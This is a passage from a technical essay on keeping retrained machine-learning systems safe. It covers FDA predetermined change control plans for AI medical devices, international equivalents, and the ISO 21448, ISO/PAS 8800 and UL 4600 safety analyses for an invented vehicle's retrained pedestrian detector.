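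Tight bounds on changes are easier to review but harder to stay within. The FDA accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes, so manufacturers can gain more freedom by providing more evidence. What suits one device may be inappropriate for another with greater risks. The FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss a draft plan before they apply, but it does not authorize plans in those discussions.

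### The patient monitor and the ventilator

The FDA's guidance uses hypothetical devices to illustrate the limits on pre-approved changes. One is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that the false-alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's.

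The guidance uses letters in place of numbers, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the original software detects 92% of episodes and the plan allows this sensitivity to fall by at most two percentage points. The manufacturer collects new data, retrains the model and tests it as the protocol prescribes. False alarms fall significantly, and the statistical analysis shows that sensitivity is no lower than 90%. The manufacturer then updates the labelling, informs users, records the change in its quality system and releases the new version without a new submission.

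In the second version of the story, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that sensitivity and the false-alarm rate have not changed, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, and the prediction might help nurses more than fewer false alarms would. But it needs a new submission, because the plan contained no such claim and no methods for testing a forecast. This is reasonable on safety grounds, since testing whether an alarm sounds during an episode does not show how often an early warning is wrong or how staff respond to one.

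In the ventilator example, the software recommends settings for a patient's ventilator, which a clinician then enters. Its plan permits retraining for patients with a particular condition, for whom the manufacturer originally had too little data, and allows separate versions for different sites. If the manufacturer follows the protocol and the new recommendations meet the criteria for patient outcomes and adverse events, it can install the update at the sites concerned. If it has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, it needs a new submission, even though the change itself is on the list and the retrained model may be excellent.

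Changing the reference standard changes what the score means. If the CT manufacturer replaced its three radiologists with one, the software's measured sensitivity could rise merely because that radiologist missed some of the same faint bleeds as the software. The software could then meet the same acceptance criterion without detecting any more bleeds.

The remaining examples follow the same pattern.

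| Hypothetical device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion analysis for primary care | Use with more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Heat-sensing cameras; a version for patients to use themselves |
| Assistance with shoulder ultrasound | Retraining that significantly improves both sensitivity and specificity | A labelling claim of better performance in a subset of children |
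| Checking feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity; more makes of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Imaging system sold with a drug | Faster detection of lesions, with minimum sensitivity and specificity | A new patient population; a different dose of the drug |

The ultrasound case shows how easily a change can fall outside a manufacturer's plan. Children are already within the device's indications for use, and the retrained model performs better for some of them. The manufacturer still needs a submission to add that improvement to the labelling, because its plan did not list it.

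### Failed tests, deviations and revised plans

If a new version misses an acceptance criterion and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and keep the old version in use. The FDA allows another test if an analysis of the cause shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan, for example because someone loaded the wrong files. The exception is sensible, but the manufacturer does the analysis and has an interest in finding an outside cause, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for the protocol to limit repeat tests.

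Releasing the version anyway would be a deviation, as would releasing a version after skipping part of the protocol or finding that the protocol could not be followed. A deviation generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which means federal law bars its sale and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer does not deviate by deciding not to make a planned change, or by submitting a new application for a change its plan covers.

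A manufacturer may learn from experience that the plan itself needs to change, for example because a target was unrealistic or a different metric would be better. Changing the plan will generally require a new submission too, since loosening a criterion can affect safety as much as changing the model. If the device has otherwise changed little, the FDA intends to focus its review on the revised plan. Some manufacturers can use the special 510(k), a shorter route for changes to their own devices. Manufacturers cannot use the revised plan until the FDA authorizes it.

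If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot resolve problems with the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA may still authorize the device. However, the FDA must refuse a plan in a premarket approval application if the manufacturing controls do not meet the quality rules. In a 510(k), it may withhold clearance if failures to meet those rules are likely to present a serious risk to health.

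### Which version a later device is compared with

Section 515C also requires a 510(k) applicant whose predicate has a plan to compare its device with the predicate as the FDA cleared or approved it, before any changes made under the plan. This prevents versions that the FDA has never reviewed from becoming the basis for new clearances.

Suppose the CT software had a sensitivity of 90% at clearance and reaches 94% after several planned updates. A competitor that names it as a predicate must compare its own product with the 90% version, a lower standard than the market sets, because hospitals now use the better one. But if the comparison used the latest version, an applicant could rely on a model whose test results only its manufacturer had assessed, and a mistake in those tests could affect the next company's clearance. If planned updates have instead lowered the software's sensitivity within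 its margin, the competitor still has to match the original figure.

An updated version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. That submission summarizes the changes made under the plan so that reviewers understand the current device, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether each change was adequate. Brown and Szewczyk advise companies to consider the timing of their next application, because a manufacturer that wants its improved version to serve as a predicate has to seek a clearance it could otherwise have avoided.

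### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have used the scheme. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues searched FDA databases and found 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had plans. The earliest plan in that period dates from the third quarter of 2023, after Congress had passed section 515C. The count excludes Caption Guidance. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes a marked rise in plans in 2024, mainly for cardiovascular and radiology devices, which account for most of the AI software the FDA authorizes anyway.

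Some plans have covered changes other than retraining. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official responsible for digital health, told the panel reported by RAPS that at least a handful of authorized plans allowed changes such as use with another compatible device or the addition of a human genetic variant. She had said earlier that plans might not typically suit changes to the indications for use (Al-Faruque, 2024, *FDA official discusses use cases, limits for device PCCPs*). The two statements are consistent because naming another compatible device can change the written indications while barely changing what the software does.

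Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices, and suspect there are unidentified barriers. Their count is not enough to establish either, because some manufacturers may not intend to retrain, and those who applied before December 2024 had only a draft to work from. It also does not show how many of the 43 manufacturers have released an update under their plans, or whether patients benefited. A better measure would be the share of manufacturers who retrain regularly and have a plan, but nobody has published that figure.

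The FDA is still explaining the scheme. *CDRH New* (2026), its device centre's list of updates, shows that on 20 October 2026 the agency published a web page on plans and a set of hypothetical examples for novel devices. An entry for 16 September, which may matter more to radiology, records a notice on exempting two kinds of software from premarket notification, one that detects or diagnoses abnormalities and one that moves urgent scans up the queue. The CT software is broadly of this kind. If an exemption covered it, the manufacturer would not need a 510(k) for most retraining, or a plan to avoid one, and the number of plans could fall in one of the fields where they are most common.

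### Schemes outside the United States

Japan legislated before the United States did. Its IDATEN scheme came into force in September 2020 under an amendment to the country's law on medicines and devices. Once the authorities have confirmed a manufacturer's plan for future improvements, the manufacturer can make them by notifying the authorities instead of applying for a new approval each time. Japanese regulators are therefore told of each change, whereas under an American PCCP the manufacturer records each planned change in its own files, and the FDA may not hear of it until the next submission or inspection.

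In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed on five principles for plans covering machine-learning devices. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and written with the product's whole life in mind. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where device regulators from several countries work to align their rules, used the same headings in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (N90), finalized in August 2026.

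N90 closely follows the American model. It has a description of changes, a change plan and an impact assessment, and it limits changes to the original intended use. But it applies to all medical device software, with or without AI, so it has no separate heading for retraining. Its wording on acceptance criteria is stricter. They should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The last condition is a useful addition because a manufacturer could meet a quantitative criterion with an improvement too small to matter to patients.

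The document does not make a plan approved in one country valid in others. The IMDRF warns that some countries may not accept plans, that some may prohibit local versions, and that countries differ on which changes need approval. A plan contains exactly the changes that would otherwise need approval, so a manufacturer selling the CT software in five countries could need five different lists. Some countries may also allow minor revisions to a plan without a new authorization, which would let the manufacturer correct a plan in one market while waiting for a decision in another.

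The United Kingdom helped write the principles but does not yet have an equivalent of section 515C. The MHRA's 2022 programme to reform software and AI device regulation included change control plans among its intended measures. The EU AI Act's exemption for changes planned at the initial assessment resembles a PCCP, but the EU's device regulations have no matching procedure. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise those regulations would let a manufacturer agree a plan with its notified body. Canada has moved further. In its 2025 guidance on machine-learning devices, Health Canada invites manufacturers to include a plan in their applications. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) calls worldwide adoption "burgeoning", which fits the number of agencies writing rules better than the number of devices with plans.

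### Objections to advance approval

Reviewers approve a plan before the models it covers exist. They see only the test design, whereas in an ordinary 510(k) they see the test results and can ask about anything odd in them. The manufacturer later decides whether its own model has passed.

The main reply is that most of the assurance comes from a good test design. The FDA expects the manufacturer to generate the information a submission would have contained and keep it on file. The manufacturer must also commit to acceptance criteria before it knows the results, which removes the temptation to choose a flattering metric afterwards. In this respect, a plan can be more demanding than a 510(k) written after the company has seen its data.

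This reply holds only for harms that somebody thought to measure. In the invented fleet described earlier, the new detector's small loss by day outweighed its gain at night. If such a plan covered the vehicle and its only criterion concerned night-time detection, the update would pass. With a daytime criterion it might fail, but only if the test were large enough to reveal a loss of one in 10,000. A reviewer examining the results might notice an unexpected pattern in the daytime misses, but a list of criteria written a year earlier gives nobody a reason to look for one.

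The FDA keeps plans for future changes narrow. It refuses to accept most new indications in them because these are difficult to assess in advance. How much a reviewer can safely approve before seeing the change therefore depends on how well the planned tests cover the ways the model could get worse.

Outsiders know even less than the reviewers. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates, with trade secrets left out. Yet of the 43 devices in the study that Eglovitch reports, 90% had a reported list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a notification plan and 72% an impact assessment. All four were reported for 72%, leaving at least one part unreported for about a dozen devices. The FDA is unlikely to have authorized a plan with no list of modifications, so the missing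 parts are probably in the plans but not in the public record.

A hospital deciding whether to accept automatic updates needs to know how much sensitivity an update is allowed to lose. Manufacturers can argue that detailed protocols would help competitors and that users mainly need to know how the current version performs. That is a fair reason to withhold training methods but a poor one to withhold acceptance criteria, because a competitor gains little from knowing the permitted loss of sensitivity. Notification is also uneven. Of the devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on labelling or instructions for use, 33% on messages in the interface, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release notes, with some using several methods. A radiologist who has used the same software for two years is unlikely to reread the instructions after each update.

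Companies complain, conversely, that a plan narrow enough to satisfy the FDA may be too narrow to use. The patient monitor still needed a submission when it gained a valuable ability, and the ventilator software needed one when its method changed. Preparing a plan also takes time at a bad time, just before launch, and machine-learning methods may have moved on by the time the manufacturer wants to retrain. The IMDRF acknowledges this burden and suggests that a manufacturer can launch without a plan and add one to its first application for a change, when it has data from real use and a better idea of what needs improving.

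That approach suits the CT software well. After a year on the market, its manufacturer would know which scanners cause trouble and how much new data arrives each month. It could then seek approval for a plan with one or two changes that it expects to repeat many times. Plans are most useful for routine retraining that keeps the software's purpose the same, because a single review can replace a long series of nearly identical ones. They are much less useful to a company that expects each new model to do something its predecessor could not.

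Broader plans would address the companies' complaint, but reviewers would have to approve more changes without seeing them. Requiring manufacturers to notify the FDA of each release, as Japan does, and to publish their acceptance criteria would ease that conflict and add only a modest burden. The FDA could then allow somewhat wider bounds and find out sooner if it had misjudged them.

### Generative AI devices

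The guidance applies to every AI-enabled device but fits some kinds of AI better than others. The FDA notes that most of the plans it had reviewed were for machine-learning devices, and that it tailored many of its recommendations to them. The devices in the guidance's examples all produce outputs that a manufacturer can score against a reference standard or a patient outcome. A generative device, such as software that drafts radiology reports, can describe the same scan correctly in many ways and can make errors that no list of findings would cover. Sensitivity and specificity measure only part of its performance, so its manufacturer would struggle to write the acceptance criteria that a plan needs.

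The update may come from a supplier rather than the manufacturer. Suppose the drafting software runs on a language model that the supplier replaces twice a year. The device manufacturer may not know what data the supplier used or which parts of the model changed, although the guidance asks for both. The manufacturer could keep using a fixed version and test each replacement before switching, but a plan written before the replacement exists would have to rely almost entirely on testing the finished product. The plan would also fail if the supplier withdrew the fixed version before the replacement had passed its tests.

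The FDA opened a consultation on generative AI-enabled devices on 18 August 2026 with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, listed in its device updates. Two months later, at a conference in Boston, US and UK regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The discussion paper doesn't change any legal duties, so for now a manufacturer that wants advance approval to update a generative device has to meet the same conditions as the makers of the CT software and the patient monitor, including acceptance criteria fixed before the new model exists.

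## Redoing the hazard analysis of a vehicle's perception under SOTIF

A PCCP specifies in advance the tests a retrained medical model must pass. Car manufacturers mostly assess their own updates, so after each retraining they must decide which parts of the original safety analysis to repeat. For perception, much of that analysis follows ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken.

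### How a working detector can be dangerous

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, deals with malfunctions. An engineer who applies it to the invented vehicle looks for hardware failures or programming errors that could stop the brakes from working, and adds safeguards. But the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) writes in the introduction to ISO 21448 that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". That assumption suits a brake controller, whose designers can specify the right response to each input, but not a pedestrian detector. The detector's network may give a person in a dark coat a score too low to count as a detection even though the camera, processor and code all work as designed, and an engineer applying ISO 26262 would then find no fault to repair.

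ISO 21448 attributes such misses to functional insufficiencies, meaning that the specification is incomplete or the technology cannot meet it. The standard applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret the vehicle's surroundings, from emergency braking to full automation. ISO acknowledges that these insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but they need different remedies. After retraining, the manufacturer still needs ISO 26262 for tasks such as ensuring that the new weights reach the vehicle uncorrupted, but it needs ISO 21448 to address whether the retrained model recognizes people well enough.

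Neither standard is a law, but regulators rely on ISO 21448. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) notes. German rules on autonomous driving accept compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

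A SOTIF analysis traces harm back through a chain of causes. A triggering condition is a circumstance in a driving scenario that exposes a weakness in a component. The component then gives a wrong output, which can make the vehicle behave hazardously. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. For the invented vehicle, the triggering condition might be a person in dark clothing on an unlit crossing. The detector handles low contrast badly and misses the person, so the vehicle does not slow down.

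A wrong output does not always lead to hazardous behaviour. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that misreads an unfamiliar stop sign as a different sign that also requires stopping, so the car stops anyway. Analysts therefore have to trace how each kind of detector error affects what the vehicle does. A retrained detector can make the same number of errors as its predecessor and still be more dangerous if more of them occur where the vehicle has no other protection.

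### The steps of ISO 21448

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the process clause by clause. The manufacturer first specifies the function and its design, then identifies hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian or braking without cause. It can set a behaviour aside only if people can generally control the resulting hazards or the hazards cause no harm. Putze and colleagues criticize this yes-or-no test because ISO 26262 grades both severity and controllability, and ISO 21448 gives no general reason for using a coarser scale. For each remaining behaviour, the manufacturer specifies how much risk it will accept.

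Engineers next search for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that trigger them. If they conclude that the function is not safe enough, they can improve a component, restrict the function or hand control back to the driver. They then update the specification and repeat the process. Retraining the detector on night-time images is an improvement of this kind. But ISO defines a "functional modification" as a change to the functional specification, which retraining leaves unchanged. A manufacturer could cite that definition to avoid restarting the process, but the analysis concerns the vehicle's behaviour, which retraining changes.

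When the design needs no further changes, the manufacturer plans its verification and validation. Verification covers known scenarios and tests sensing, planning and actuation both separately and as an integrated system. Validation also has to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, for example through long drives on public roads. Safety staff then review all the results and decide whether to recommend release.

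Once the vehicle is in use, the manufacturer monitors it to check the risk estimate made at release and to find new risks as the surroundings change. ISO added the clause on operation in the 2022 edition, which followed a preliminary specification published in 2019.

### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples here come from the invented vehicle.

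| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person in dark clothing on an unlit crossing | A person in light clothing under a street lamp |
| **Unknown** | A reflection on a wet road that the detector reports as a person | A person in an unusual costume, whom the detector recognizes |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They change the design to make known hazardous scenarios safe, and they look for unknown ones so that they can list and address them.

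Retraining can change whether any scenario is hazardous, because that depends on the model version in the vehicle. It does not change which scenarios the engineers know about. If a known scenario becomes hazardous, a test should reveal it. An unknown scenario that becomes hazardous is a greater problem. Suppose the old detector recognized a person in an unusual costume and the new one does not. Nobody knew that the old detector handled this case, so there is no test to show that the new one fails.

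### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

An acceptance criterion states what level of risk is reasonable. It can be qualitative, or it can be a figure from traffic statistics, such as one accident in a given distance. A validation target is a value that the manufacturer uses to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance test of a set length. One criterion may need several targets.

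An annex to ISO 21448 connects the two with a formula:

A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

Here A is the accepted rate of harm and R is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. P(E) is the probability that the behaviour happens where it could cause harm, P(C) is the probability that nobody then prevents the harm, and P(S) is the probability that the harm reaches a given severity.

Suppose a manufacturer accepts one serious injury per 100 million kilometres from unnecessary braking. Another car is close behind in 10% of unnecessary braking events, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 5% of those, and 2% of the collisions cause a serious injury. One unnecessary braking event in 10,000 therefore causes a serious injury, so the manufacturer can tolerate one such event every 10,000 kilometres. It must calculate separately how far the fleet has to drive to demonstrate that rate.

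Putze and colleagues object that these probabilities depend on the system, so the manufacturer cannot take them from general field data. Retraining can therefore change them. Suppose the old detector mostly triggered needless braking on empty country roads, while the new one does so at busy city crossings, where another car is close behind in 40% of cases. The tolerable rate falls to one event every 40,000 kilometres. The acceptance criterion has not changed, but a validation target calculated for the old detector is now four times too lenient.

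### What the night-image update reopens

ISO 21448 also describes a way to split the rate of a hazardous behaviour into two factors: how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the system fails under that condition. Separating them helps to show which parts of the analysis a manufacturer can keep after retraining. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 pedestrians the invented fleet meets each month after dark wear dark clothing on unlit crossings. If the old detector recognizes 0.8% of these 2,000 too late to brake, there are 16 late recognitions a month. If the retrained detector is late for only 0.3%, there are six.

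The manufacturer can keep the figure of 2,000, because the detector's weights do not influence how people dress or where they cross, but it has to measure the failure rate again. Reusing the 2,000 is safe only for some systems, because an automated vehicle that plans its own route also influences which situations it meets, as Putze and colleagues point out.

If the validation target for this condition allows 0.5% late recognitions, the dark-clothed pedestrian case moves from "hazardous" to "not hazardous." Six people a month are still recognized too late for the vehicle to brake, so "not hazardous" means only that the risk is within the agreed limit.

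The new detector could also cause unnecessary braking. It has learned to respond to fainter outlines so that it can detect people in dark clothing, but on a wet road it may also respond to the reflection of somebody standing safely on the pavement, making the vehicle brake hard. The hazard analysis already listed unnecessary braking as a hazardous behaviour, but it didn't list reflections as a triggering condition, because the old detector ignored them. The engineers tested the new version thoroughly on dark clothing, but those tests would not reveal the problem with reflections.

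The table sorts the analyses by what each depends on. This sorting is inferred from the structure of ISO 21448, and other engineers might sort them slightly differently.

| Analysis | After the night-image update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Function and operational design domain | Keep | The update changes neither |
| Hazardous behaviour of the vehicle | Keep after a short review | Late and unnecessary braking are hazardous whatever the weights |
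| Acceptance criteria | Keep | Tolerable harm does not depend on the detector |
| Validation targets | Recalculate | Errors may now occur in more dangerous places |
| Triggering conditions | Redo, starting from the old list | The new detector may have new weaknesses |
| Tests of the brakes | Keep | The hardware and braking code are the same |
| Tests of the decision to brake | Keep only if the detector's scores mean the same as before | The core's threshold was set for the old detector |
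| Tests of sensing and of the whole vehicle | Rerun | The results describe the old detector |
| Validation against unknown scenarios | Rerun | Scenarios nobody has listed may have become hazardous |
| Decision on release | Repeat | It rests on the new results |
| Monitoring in operation | Keep the procedures, restart the counts | Earlier incidents belong to the old version |

Rerunning only the night-time tests of sensing could miss daytime regressions. Success in one condition is also weak evidence about another, as Patel and Jung (2026) found in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, using laser-based detectors trained to find cars. The detectors rejected any detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Patel and Jung chose each threshold to keep wrong detections below a set share of the accepted ones in one condition, then applied it unchanged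 in another. When they chose a threshold in clear weather for a limit of 10%, wrong detections averaged 9% of the accepted ones there and 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections had not fallen, so an engineer who checked only that measure would have missed the increase.

Thresholds also failed in one direction between two separately trained detectors, a case closer to retraining. The detectors were trained on different datasets, so the experiment does not show how much of the failure came from the training itself. Still, the invented manufacturer has good reason to check the score at which its certified core brakes, under each condition, after every update.

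These results assume that frames are independent, although successive frames show almost the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, only five of 240 comparisons were conclusive. By their formula, testing a 1% limit requires at least 368 independent recordings per condition, with no wrong acceptance in any of them. One of their two datasets had 67 test recordings, at most 12 of them in rain. A manufacturer with millions of images can therefore have too little evidence about rain if its images of rain come from only a few drives.

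### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

ISO 21448 names machine learning as a source of insufficiencies, but it also covers many other technologies. In December 2024 ISO published a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, to be used with ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. It covers risks from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It does not cover conventional code just because that code is used with a neural network. For example, engineers still assess a pre-processing component without AI under ISO 26262, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025).

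*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, works through the method in detail for a stop sign detector. Vehicle-level analysis limits how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers use that limit, the frame rate and the braking distance to derive a requirement that the detector find any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Further requirements limit false detections and cap the error in a sign's position at 1.2 metres.

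Hawkins then translates these requirements into a single score for developers, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and obscured or damaged signs. A single score makes it easier to choose between models, but a retrained version could reach 0.90 again with fewer false detections and more missed signs. The manufacturer would therefore also have to recheck the separate requirements for misses, false detections and position.

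The data have their own requirements, each traceable to a safety requirement. In the BSI case, the images must resemble those from the vehicle's camera, show signs used on British roads and represent every viable combination of the listed conditions. The developers had about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, taken in Germany. They removed signs not used in Britain and added artificial images because heavy rain was too rare. Covering every viable combination is difficult because the listed conditions allow up to 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 across the 43 classes, more than the number of images. Many of these are impossible or irrelevant, but someone has to justify leaving each one out.

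People who had not worked on the model then assembled the verification data, adding extra images of difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the scale used in the test. If the requirements cannot be met in thicker fog, the vehicle may have to stop operating in those conditions. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report such limits to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. The developers of the invented detector would have to do this every month, since each version may have different limits.

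The specification also requires developers to prepare for changes after release. They must be able to revise their datasets in response to weaknesses observed in use, and must define safety requirements that support measures during operation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes runtime monitoring and adaptation based on real-world data in the life cycle. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), the assurance argument, which explains why the evidence shows the AI system to be safe, also spans the whole life cycle.

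For the night-image update, the developers would revise the data requirements before retraining. They might require images of wet roads with reflections and no people in the vehicle's path, so that the network does not learn to treat every faint upright shape as a pedestrian. But Hawkins works through only one pass of the life cycle and does not show how much of the argument would still hold after a second, so manufacturers that retrain monthly have to work that out themselves.

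### No standard figure for acceptable risk

ISO 21448 lists several ways to justify an acceptance criterion but does not set the level of safety a manufacturer must reach. The manufacturer can require the new system to be at least as good as a comparable existing one, or to prevent more harm than it causes. It can also reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or keep the added risk small compared with the natural death rate of the healthiest age group. Two competent companies could pick different justifications and arrive at different limits for the same function. Putze and colleagues point out that the standard does not strictly require a numerical criterion, and Betschinske and colleagues add that it prescribes no confidence level for the statistics.

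ISO/PAS 8800 does not solve this problem. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that the specification assumes somebody has already divided the vehicle's risk limit into targets for each component, and that nobody has done this for level 3 systems.

There is a fair case for leaving the figure open, since a parking aid and a driverless taxi could hardly share one. For retraining, a consistent figure matters more than a universal one, so the manufacturer should fix its criterion and confidence level in advance, as with the acceptance criteria in a PCCP, and keep both from one version to the next.

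### Scenarios nobody has listed and evidence from older versions

Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to describe scenarios completely enough to cover every real-world influence. Abrecht and colleagues explain that engineers can describe a junction by its lanes, traffic and weather, but cannot specify every colour, texture and pattern of light a camera might record there.

Engineers who use SOTIF reply that it does not require a complete list of scenarios. It requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, followed by monitoring to check that judgement. Abrecht and colleagues add that every automated driving system faces unknown scenarios, whether or not it uses neural networks. The engineers' reply is good for a system that stays the same, because each uneventful month adds a little confidence.

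That confidence does not automatically carry over when the detector is retrained each month. Suppose the invented manufacturer drove 500,000 test kilometres with the old detector and recorded no hazardous behaviour. The old detector handled thousands of situations that nobody noted because nothing went wrong, and the new detector has not yet handled any of them.

The industry's main answer is to record the raw sensor data on test drives and replay them through each new version. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice and accept that it can replace a separate road test for each software change during development, if the manufacturer has validated the replay method and has not changed the hardware. The night-image update meets the hardware condition because the cameras are the same. In principle, the manufacturer could replay the recordings from all 500,000 kilometres through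 the new detector within days, which would be impossible on the road.

Replay still has limits. The manufacturer must have kept the original images, because the new detector can't be run on a log of the old one's outputs. If the new version would have braked where the old one drove on, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Old recordings also slowly become less relevant as traffic changes. Most importantly, replay reveals only problems that the recordings contain. If the test drives included few wet nights, the reflections would probably remain undiscovered.

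Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it. For the night-image update, a sensible programme would replay the whole archive, including daytime recordings, and add new drives in the conditions where the detector has changed most. Dark, wet streets deserve particular attention because the archive lacks them and the engineers have deliberately changed how the detector responds to faint shapes.

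### Revisions under way

Both documents are due for replacement. The second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to the project page for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. In October it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define terms and concepts and is the first part of a series of standards to follow ISO/PAS 8800.

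Two technical reports begun in June 2026 may help with retraining sooner. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Until the new texts appear, manufacturers have to work with the 2022 and 2024 editions.

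## Keeping the safety case valid from one release to the next

Repeating the SOTIF analysis gives the manufacturer new test results for its retrained detector. Somebody still has to judge whether those results and the earlier evidence it kept show that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Manufacturers set out that judgement in a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, lists what their safety cases must address, including later software updates. We assume that the invented vehicle drives itself, so the standard applies to it.

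### What UL 4600 asks of a manufacturer

Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards organization, developed UL 4600 with Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, and issued it in April 2020. The current edition, the third, is dated 17 March 2023 (UL, 2023). Underwriters Laboratories states that the standard defines neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor acceptable levels of risk.

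Instead, it prescribes topics. Its core chapters consist of numbered clauses with more detailed "prompt elements", which range from mandatory to recommended and include a list of pitfalls (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). The manufacturer has to consider each relevant element and argue that the risk is acceptable. It can exclude snow from the operational design domain, for example, but must then explain what the vehicle will do if snow falls unexpectedly during a journey, and show that such snowfall will be rare enough. If the invented manufacturer excluded unlit streets, it would likewise have to deal with a street whose lamps had failed.

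UL 4600 is a consensus standard written by industry, insurers, researchers, consumer groups and public agencies. Manufacturers have to follow it only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. A US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of automated trucks in interstate commerce to establish a safety case, and UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes UL 4600, recommends the standard as a way to do so. The publisher names the delivery company Gatik as a user. In a presentation, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) listed Argo AI, which has since closed, Aurora, Baidu, Nissan and three insurers among the standard's supporters, but support at its launch doesn't show that they followed it. Manufacturers can keep their safety cases private, so nobody outside the industry can count the users reliably.

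UL 4600 leaves much of the technical work to other standards. A manufacturer can use ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for perception, then use UL 4600 to check the results for gaps. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, also asks for a safety case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes it as concentrating on design, verification and validation, and as complementary to UL 4600. For the night-image update, ISO/TS 5083 would mainly help the manufacturer plan and run the new tests, and UL 4600 would help it examine whether the tests support its claims about the vehicle.

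### Updates and safety performance indicators

UL 4600 requires manufacturers to mitigate the risks of software updates, and its clause on updates calls for analysing how each one affects safety. Change impact analysis means tracing which requirements, arguments and evidence a change may have invalidated. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests running targeted regression tests for minor changes and re-evaluating the system when core behaviour changes. Retraining is hard to classify this way because it leaves the specification unchanged but may change core behaviour.

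After the analysis, the manufacturer updates the argument and the evidence, and also has to consider its safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. A breach of the threshold shows that the claim may be false. Many useful measurements are not SPIs. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of smooth cornering, which passengers appreciate but which may have little to do with crashes.

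Suppose the manufacturer in the invented example claims that its detector meets the 0.5% limit on late recognitions of people in dark clothing on unlit crossings. The SPI then allows its fleet ten of these late recognitions a month. The old detector had 16, which falsified the claim, while the new one has six, which is within the threshold.

However, Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false even while its SPI stays within bounds. A vehicle can record that it detected someone late, but not that it failed to detect someone at all. If the new detector missed five more people completely, the true number would be 11, but the SPI would still show six.

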